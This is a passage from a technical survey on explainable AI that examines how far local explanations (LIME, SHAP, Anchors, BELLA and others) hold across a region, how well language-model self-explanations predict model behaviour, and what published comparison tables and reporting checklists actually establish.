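The proof uses two kinds of model with identical explanations. With a margin of 0.01, between 49% and 51% of the explanations are bad for one kind, and between 53% and 55% for the other. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct the models so that an auditor learns nothing about which kind it is from a few outputs in the same region. The auditor has to wait for enough people from that region.

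They also give an auditing method that works with an amount of data on the order of

1/η² + 1/(λγ²η²)

ignoring logarithms. It splits the sample in two and uses one half to check the explanations in the other. Halving the smallest region roughly doubles the data this method needs, so the two results agree on how the requirement grows.

To show how small regions can get, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use a population spread over three nested spheres in d dimensions. The model gives the inner and outer spheres one label and the middle sphere the other. In their example, the explanation for someone on the outer sphere is a linear classifier on a ball. A large ball includes curved parts of several spheres, which no flat boundary can separate. They prove that the explanation has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most 3^(1−d). This maximum mass is about one person in 20,000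 for ten features and one in 69 trillion for 30.

With the constants in the proof and a margin of 0.01, the lower bound for the 30-feature case is about two billion people. For a region covering one person in a million, it is only about 128. The theorem is weak for regions that small, so this doesn't mean 129 people would be enough, since hardly any two of them would share such a region. With γ = 0.1 and the same margin, the formula for the auditing method gives about a trillion people.

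The spheres are an extreme case. In the loan example with eight irrelevant features, a box still covers 55% of applicants, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors on tabular data with few features can be audited. The lower bound also concerns fine distinctions, such as telling 50% from 54%, and doesn't apply to an auditor who only wants to know whether most explanations are bad.

*Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) suggests that a single tiny region need not ruin an audit of rules. It studies how to estimate the average label in the region around each input, which for a rule is its precision. The amount of data required depends mainly on the largest number of inputs that can be picked so that none lies in another's region. If the regions overlap heavily, this number is small and the task is easy. If the number is 100, for example, at most 0.2% of people can have a region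 that covers less than one person in 100,000, and an auditor who cares only about the average error can ignore them. The same theory shows that knowing the model completely isn't always enough to determine a rule's precision, because precision also depends on the population.

An auditor who can choose the inputs avoids most of this difficulty. The auditor can take all 459 test points that support a purity of 99% from inside the region, however rare the region is in the population. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore conclude that audits of complex models need a third party with more access than customers have.

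### When the explanation is in words

When a language model explains an answer in a sentence or two, the explanation also has an implied region, which consists of the other questions for which a reader can infer the model's answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too.

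They define two measures over such questions. *Simulation precision* is the share of questions on which the model's actual answer matches the one the reader inferred, so it corresponds to one minus the local loss. *Simulation generality* is one minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions. It takes the place of local mass but measures variety instead of probability, so an explanation that applied to only two questions would still score highly if the two were very different.

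For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision was between 77% and 84% on yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and between 85% and 93% on choosing the better of two replies. When Chen and colleagues made the models justify answers they had not chosen, precision on the yes-or-no questions fell to 38%, so the measure does detect bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation with generality or with how plausible people found the explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap between persuasive and accurate explanations. It asked models which edits to a text would change their answer. Larger models more often named edits that worked, but when a prompt led to smaller, more human-like edits, those edits worked less often.

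*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the measures to longer outputs. No reader can predict the exact wording of a summary, so the researchers break the explanation into separate points and count how many appear in the new output. The table shows their results for GPT-4 Turbo, with people as judges.

| Task | Explanation given | Generality | Precision |
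|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | before the output | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | after the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | before the output | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | after the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The medical explanations were both narrower and less precise, so a narrow explanation isn't necessarily reliable. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Limpijankit and colleagues told the model to keep its explanations of summaries abstract, and a point such as "mention the key event" fits almost any article and almost any summary of it.

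A precision of 80% may also say little about the explanation if the reader could have guessed most of the answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this with the *normalized simulatability gain*:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The study tested 18 models on seven datasets, most of them tabular data, such as medical and employment records, converted to text. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, acted as readers. Each reader saw a model's answer for one case, with or without the model's explanation, and predicted the model's answer for another case that differed in at most two features. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the readers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%. This is a normalized gain of 35%, meaning 35% of the possible improvement. Normalized gains for the 18 models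 ranged from 11% to 37%.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, even though that principle still called for staying on course.

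In this test, the researchers choose the same region for every explanation. This makes the gains comparable but doesn't measure how far each explanation applies. The conclusions still held at other maximum distances.

Part of the gain doesn't depend on the model being explained. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the normalized gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a larger difference with questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18 on average, so most of what readers learned was about the passage.

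The study also put feature attributions into words and tested them the same way. Naming the most important sentence improved predictions of answers to new questions by 10 to 17 points, while naming the most important word or word fragment changed them by about one point at most. Of the attributions tested, a list of important words is the closest to a bare list of feature weights.

The size of the gain can depend on how the questions are altered and on the reader. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth compared several ways of altering a question, such as replacing a key term or changing "all" to "some". Explanations improved a weaker reader's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger reader's by about 15, and the two readers benefited most from different kinds of change. A report of the gain therefore needs to describe the test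 questions and the reader, much as a report of coverage needs to specify the distribution.

Behaviour that nobody planted or selected in advance is a harder test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd responses to real prompts and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in one of 30. They then asked an AI agent to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools that read a model's internal activity than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually included both the concept behind an edit and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. For one tool, the output explicitly said that the concept caused the behaviour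 in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

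## What do comparison tables of explanation methods establish?

Researchers could compare explanation methods by local loss and local mass, but published tables mostly use other measures. In a preliminary review of 160 publications, Speith found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations. A typical table has fewer than ten columns, so the choice of columns can decide which method looks best.

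The evidence that an entry in a comparison table needs depends on what its column records. If a tick means that a method produces a certain output, such as a weight for each feature, a reader can check it by running the software. If a tick means that the method satisfies an axiom, a mathematical property that must hold for every model, it needs a proof, and a single counterexample refutes it. A measured score needs an experiment, and scores can rank methods only if the researchers measured the same thing for each method.

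### Ticks depend on the version of the method

Radulovic and colleagues compared BELLA with LIME, SHAP and MAPLE on seven criteria. Three of these are yes-or-no: whether the method can suggest changes that would lead to a different output, whether it avoids randomness, and whether a reader can calculate the output from the feature values. They conclude that only BELLA meets all three.

SHAP fails the test for randomness because common versions of it rely on sampling. But Sarpong and Commey describe TreeSHAP, a version that calculates exact values for models made of decision trees. One of the two black boxes in the BELLA experiments was a random forest, so TreeSHAP could have explained it without randomness.

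LIME fails the test for calculating outputs because its linear model works on bins instead of the original feature values. But a reader can still calculate an output for a neighbour by looking up its bins and adding up the weights. In LIME's explanation for the loan applicant at (0.6, 0.4), a neighbour at (0.8, 0.4) shares only the x2 bin, so its calculated score is 0.79 − 0.33 = 0.46. This is a poor estimate of the true score, which is 0.8.

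Entries in a comparison table are easier to dispute when the scoring rule is published. Sarpong and Commey compare their own survey with ten earlier ones on eight topics, and only theirs has a tick in every column. Two columns cover an axiom matrix and a reporting checklist, which none of the earlier surveys had. However, they explain that the table compares scope, not quality, and that a tick requires a dedicated section or similar unit. They also resolved doubtful cases in favour of the earlier surveys.

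### How BELLA's scores arise

Radulovic and colleagues ran the four methods on 12 tabular datasets and explained a random 10% of the cases in each. The table gives the averages with a neural network as the black box. Error and length are normalised, and lower is better for both. Generality is the share of training cases to which an explanation applies. Robustness is how similar an instance's weights are to those of its five nearest neighbours, with 1 meaning identical.

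| Method | Error | Generality | Length | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BELLA | 0.05 | 49.5% | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| MAPLE | 0.02 | 24.6% | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| LIME | 0.10 | 3.8% | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| SHAP | 0 | 0% | 0.89 | 0.69 |

SHAP's scores of zero for error and generality both follow from definitions, so no experiment could have changed them. The SHAP values and the average output always add up to the model's output at the instance, so the error there is zero. Radulovic and colleagues set the generality to zero because nobody can apply the values to another instance. An explanation that only repeated the model's output would get the same two scores.

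The generality figures for the other methods come from three different counting rules. For BELLA, Radulovic and colleagues count the cases used to fit the equation. For MAPLE, they count every training case with a weight above zero, so a case that shares a leaf with the instance in one tree counts as much as one that does so in every tree. Adding more trees to the forest can only raise this count. For LIME, they count the cases that fall in the same bin as the instance on every feature in the explanation. Under MAPLE's rule, LIME would score 100%, because its kernel gives every case some weight.

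Radulovic and colleagues also set the length of LIME's explanations to match BELLA's. Users must choose a length for LIME, and they argue that a fair comparison must fix either length or error and compare the other. But length also affects LIME's generality, because each extra feature adds a condition that cases must meet. With quartile bins and independent features, an explanation with one feature would apply to 25% of cases, and one with four features to 0.4%. On an electrical-grid dataset, BELLA used 9.4 features on average, and LIME's explanations of the same length applied to about two of the 9,000 training cases. Shorter LIME explanations would have applied to more cases, probably with larger errors, so the table shows only one of many possible trade-offs between generality and error.

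The results also varied between datasets in ways the averages don't show. On the three smallest, each with fewer than 420 cases, MAPLE had higher generality than BELLA. When the black box was a random forest, BELLA had higher generality on all 12, with an average of 64.4% against 22.7% for MAPLE. Radulovic and colleagues say that BELLA follows MAPLE closely on error, but this does not fit the telephone company data well, where typical errors were about $4 for MAPLE, $24 for BELLA and $172 for LIME. On a superconductor dataset, BELLA's error was nearly 14 times MAPLE's.

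BELLA's average generality of 49.5% also includes the Wind dataset, where one global equation covers every case. Without Wind, the average is 44.9%. A global equation can be a good explanation, but its 100% generality doesn't show that BELLA found a useful local region. A global equation also makes high robustness almost automatic, and BELLA scored 0.99 on Wind because neighbouring instances got nearly the same equation.

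Short explanations also have an advantage in the robustness column. Radulovic and colleagues compare the weights feature by feature and average the results over all features. A feature that neither explanation uses presumably counts as full agreement. BELLA uses about 14 of the 81 features in the superconductor data. Two equations that used the same 14 features with every sign reversed would still score about 0.83, because both leave out the other 67.

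### BELLA's error is at the instance, not across the region

The error column almost certainly refers only to the explained instances. Radulovic and colleagues define fidelity as how close the surrogate's value is to the black box's and don't say for which inputs, but SHAP could have zero error only at the explained instance. They say that BELLA's error would fall if it gave that instance more weight in the fit, as MAPLE does. They decided against this because they wanted an equation that holds across the neighbourhood "with the same error margin", but none of their tables tests whether BELLA's equation does so.

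The error and generality columns therefore describe different inputs, and together they don't show that BELLA's equations are accurate for half of the data. Suppose a method returned the tangent at each instance and labeled it as applying to every input. It would have zero error and 100% generality on the loan model, better than BELLA in both columns. But the tangent for the applicant at (0.6, 0.4) is off by more than 0.1 for 45% of applicants.

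Radulovic and colleagues had enough data to run a better test. The telephone company's test set has about 315 customers, and BELLA's neighbourhoods on this dataset cover 30% of cases on average, so a typical neighbourhood would contain about 95 test customers. Comparing the equation's predictions with the black box's for those customers would show how accurate the equation is across the neighbourhood, on cases that BELLA didn't use for fitting.

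The stated reason for measuring generality is sound. A patient learns little from hearing that their diabetes risk is high because their body mass index is 27 and their blood sugar is 210. Knowing that people above 25 and 200 generally have a high risk is more helpful. The second explanation is a rule with thresholds, so another patient can check whether it applies to them, which they can't do with BELLA's count of cases.

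### Why axioms don't reveal a region

Sarpong and Commey compare 27 methods on nine axioms. A tick means the method satisfies the axiom under the assumptions of its original paper, and a circle means it does so only under further conditions. An appendix gives reasons for many entries. None of the axioms concerns the region of validity.

One axiom, *completeness*, requires the weights to add up to the difference between the output and a reference output. Another, *sensitivity-(a)*, requires a feature to get a non-zero weight if the input and a reference input differ only in that feature and have different outputs. *Continuity* requires the weights to change without jumps as the input changes.

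Sarpong and Commey argue that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep, and that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They don't recommend choosing by the number of ticks in the comparison table. Counting ticks would favour exact Shapley values, with eight ticks and a circle, over LIME, with four ticks and two circles, even though Shapley values cannot predict the output for a neighbouring input.

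Some of LIME's ticks don't hold for the version commonly used with tabular data. Sarpong and Commey justify the continuity tick by the smoothness of a local linear fit, but LIME's bins make the weights jump. For the loan model, the weight on x1 jumps from +0.17 to +0.50 as the applicant's x1 passes 0.75. The appendix gives no reason for the sensitivity-(a) tick, and Garreau and von Luxburg proved the tick wrong by showing that certain kernel widths give an important feature a weight of zero. Sarpong and Commey warn that the entries refer to standard formulations and that software can differ.

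The tables list Anchors separately as a boundary case because it outputs a rule rather than a list of weights. They include it because it samples altered inputs much as LIME does and because researchers often compare attribution methods with it. They mark it "not applicable" for completeness, linearity and continuity, and they have no column for its precision or coverage, even though both describe a region.

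Anchors does get a tick for sensitivity-(a), which according to the appendix applies "analogously" to rules. The natural analogue is that a rule must include every feature that could change the prediction if it alone were changed. Anchors can violate this. Suppose the lender also refused everyone with savings below 0.02. The rule that x1 is between 0.5 and 0.75 would still have a precision of 98%, so Anchors would return this rule, which doesn't include savings, for the applicant at (0.6, 0.4). But lowering this applicant's savings to 0.01 would get them refused.

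Sarpong and Commey put experimental findings in a separate table. Some of these findings come from tests that replace a model's trained parameters with random ones and check whether the explanation changes. The results depend on the software, model and data, so they can't justify marking an axiom as satisfied. The table has no such results for LIME or for SHAP's two main versions.

### A comparison that leaves out precision and coverage

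In *ProfileXAI*, Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues (2025) describe a system that runs LIME, SHAP and Anchors on the same instance, picks one of the explanations using preset measures, and has a language model put it into words. They compared the three methods on 100 instances from each of two medical datasets. The table gives the average scores for heart disease, then thyroid cancer. Lower scores are better, except for satisfaction.

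| Method | Infidelity | Instability | Features that matter | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | – | 0.88 / 1.49 | 3.5 / 4.5 | 3.7 / 3.8 |
| LIME | 0.30 / 0.08 | 0.16 / 1.65 | 4.2 / 5.2 | 3.7 / 3.9 |
| SHAP | 0.36 / 0.23 | 1.76 / 1.97 | 8.6 / 7.6 | 3.9 / 4.1 |

The satisfaction scores come from a language model that simulated users, with 200 instances per dataset. Corrales and colleagues leave tests with human users to future work. The scores may also reflect the wording of the final text as much as the explanation method behind it.

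No column covers the region of validity. Anchors, the only one of the three methods that states a region, has a dash under infidelity because that measure requires weights. The table could have given Anchors' precision and coverage instead. Leaving these out could affect which explanation a user sees, because the system uses measures to make that choice and can't select an explanation for stating a region if it never scores the region.

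Infidelity comes closest to testing accuracy around the instance. In the standard formula, one changes the features by random amounts, multiplies each change by the feature's weight, and compares the total with the actual change in the output. This suits weights that are slopes. If x1 falls by 0.05 for the loan applicant at (0.6, 0.4), the score falls by 0.05, as the gradient predicts. Multiplying the same change by the SHAP value of +0.10 gives a predicted fall of only 0.005. Infidelity counts the difference as an error, although a SHAP value isn't a slope. The result also depends on the size of the changes, which Corrales and colleagues don't report.

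They conclude that LIME offers the best balance of infidelity and stability. But on the heart data, LIME's advantage in infidelity is only 0.06, while scores for single instances have a standard deviation of about 0.4. The advantage is much clearer on the thyroid data, but Anchors was more stable there.

The instability score measures how fast an explanation changes as the input changes. Halving every weight would halve the score, so it depends on the scale of the explanation. Corrales and colleagues don't say whether they put the weights of LIME and SHAP on a common scale, or how they measured the distance between two rules, so readers can't tell from the column which method is the most stable.

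### Fact sheets and reporting checklists

Written answers can include conditions that a tick in a table leaves out. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) proposes a 36-item form for describing an explanation method. The items cover what the method can do, how people use it, how useful its explanations are, what risks it creates and how researchers have tested it. The form also separates what a method can do in theory from what a particular implementation does.

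Several items concern the region of validity. One is whether an explanation covers a single case, a subgroup or the whole model. Another is the share of cases it applies to, which Radulovic and colleagues call generality. A third, on context, includes the conditions under which the explanation holds and the importance of each factor in it. Sokol and Flach point out that the order of conditions in a rule rarely shows their importance, so a full account of context would give weights for the factors as well as the region.

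Sokol and Flach use "completeness" to mean how generally an explanation applies, while Sarpong and Commey use it for weights that add up to the right total. SHAP values are complete in the second sense, but by the count in the BELLA tables, each explanation applies only to the case it explains. A reader who compared only the column headings of the two works would mistake this difference in vocabulary for a contradiction.

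The example sheet for LIME shows that even a detailed form can leave it unclear how widely an explanation applies. Sokol and Flach write that feature importance for tabular data cannot be generalised beyond the explained instance, and they mark the item on context as not applicable. But in their 2020 paper on LIME's bins, they say that an explanation applies to every input that falls into the same bins. The BELLA tables use a similar rule and give LIME an average generality of 3.8%. LIME's generality could therefore be zero, 3.8% or, under MAPLE's counting rule, 100%, depending on what it means for an explanation to "apply".

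The sheet is more useful on accuracy. It recommends measuring LIME's error around the instance, around the nearest decision boundary and over the whole dataset, but gives no figures for any of them. The surrogate could do well on one of these measures and badly on another, which a single fidelity score would not show. Sokol and Flach expect developers to fill in most sheets themselves, though others can contribute, so the quality of the answers will vary.

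Sarpong and Commey propose a shorter checklist of ten items for studies that use feature attributions:

1. the model and the output being explained
2. what counts as a feature and how the study displays the weights
3. the reference input or population
4. the meaning of a missing feature, or the distribution of altered inputs
5. the path or sampling method
6. the axioms that hold and those that don't
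7. the approximation error and sources of randomness
8. the results of tests with randomised models or labels
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known weaknesses that could affect the results

The checklist would have exposed several of the problems above. Item 4, for example, would have required Corrales and colleagues to state how they altered the inputs. But no item requires a stated region of validity. Item 4 covers the region where a method like LIME samples its inputs, which may differ from the region where the surrogate is accurate.

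Item 9 can provide part of what is missing. One stability measure it suggests is the largest change in the weights within a given distance of the instance. In a worked example with images, that change is 0.18 within a distance of 0.02. This measures how stable the weights are within a stated region, but not how accurate a surrogate is there.

The checklist's other worked example is a credit model with 14 features. The answers include the reference sample, an infidelity score and a warning that income correlates with the debt-to-income ratio. A researcher could reproduce the SHAP values from these answers, but a borrower couldn't tell whether another borrower's values apply to them. An eleventh item could ask for the region where the explanation applies, the acceptable error and the results on inputs that the method didn't use for fitting.

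### The main methods compared

The table compares methods by what they return and by the evidence that their explanations hold in the stated region. In the last column, "yes" means that researchers compared the explanation with the model on inputs throughout the region, not only at the explained instance. Proofs have their own entry because they cover every input in the region without sampling.

| Method | Meaning of the weights | How it expresses the region | Kind of guarantee | Accuracy tested across the region? |
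|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Effect of being in the instance's bin instead of another | None stated; the bins outline a box | None | No stated region; later studies tested it at chosen distances |
| SHAP | Share of the difference from the average output | None | Values add up exactly at the instance | No; it needs conversion to a linear model first |
| Gradients | Slope at the instance | None | Exact slope; an error bound only if curvature is limited | No |
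| MAPLE | Slopes fitted to weighted past cases | Weights on past cases, with no cut-off | None | No stated region; its developers tested it at two chosen distances |
| Anchors | No weights | Rule | Precision above a threshold, with a stated confidence | Yes, on altered copies and test cases |
| Hyperbox descriptors | No weights | Box of intervals and categories | None from the search alone | Yes, on newly sampled inputs |
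| Summary-explanations | No weights | Rule | No exceptions among recorded cases | On recorded cases only |
| Abductive and inflated explanations | No weights | Fixed values, or intervals around them | Proof for every input | Covered by the proof |
| Guarantee Regions | Those of the surrogate supplied | Box | Minimum share of the volume, with a stated confidence | Yes, on random points in the box |
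| Ecertify | Those of the surrogate supplied | Cube centred on the instance | Probability bound that depends on an unknown share of violations | Yes, on points queried in the cube |
| BELLA | Slopes fitted to similar cases | Number of cases; the distance limit is not reported | None | No; the published error is at the instance |
| R-LOCO | Rise in error without the feature, averaged over a cluster | Cluster, which a decision tree can approximate | Importances depend on one linear piece if the cluster stays within it | No surrogate to test |
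| Koriche and colleagues' linear explanations | Effects of yes-or-no conditions | All inputs with the same weighted sum | Bound on the average squared change in output | Yes, on altered copies, many of them impossible |
| GLEAMS | Slopes fitted within a box | Box | None; the target R² can fail if points run out | Only through the fit to points in the box |
| MASALA | Slopes fitted within a box | Range for each feature | None | No; the published error is at the instance |
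| Formal feature attribution | Share of abductive explanations that include the feature | None returned with the scores | Proof for each abductive explanation | No surrogate to test |
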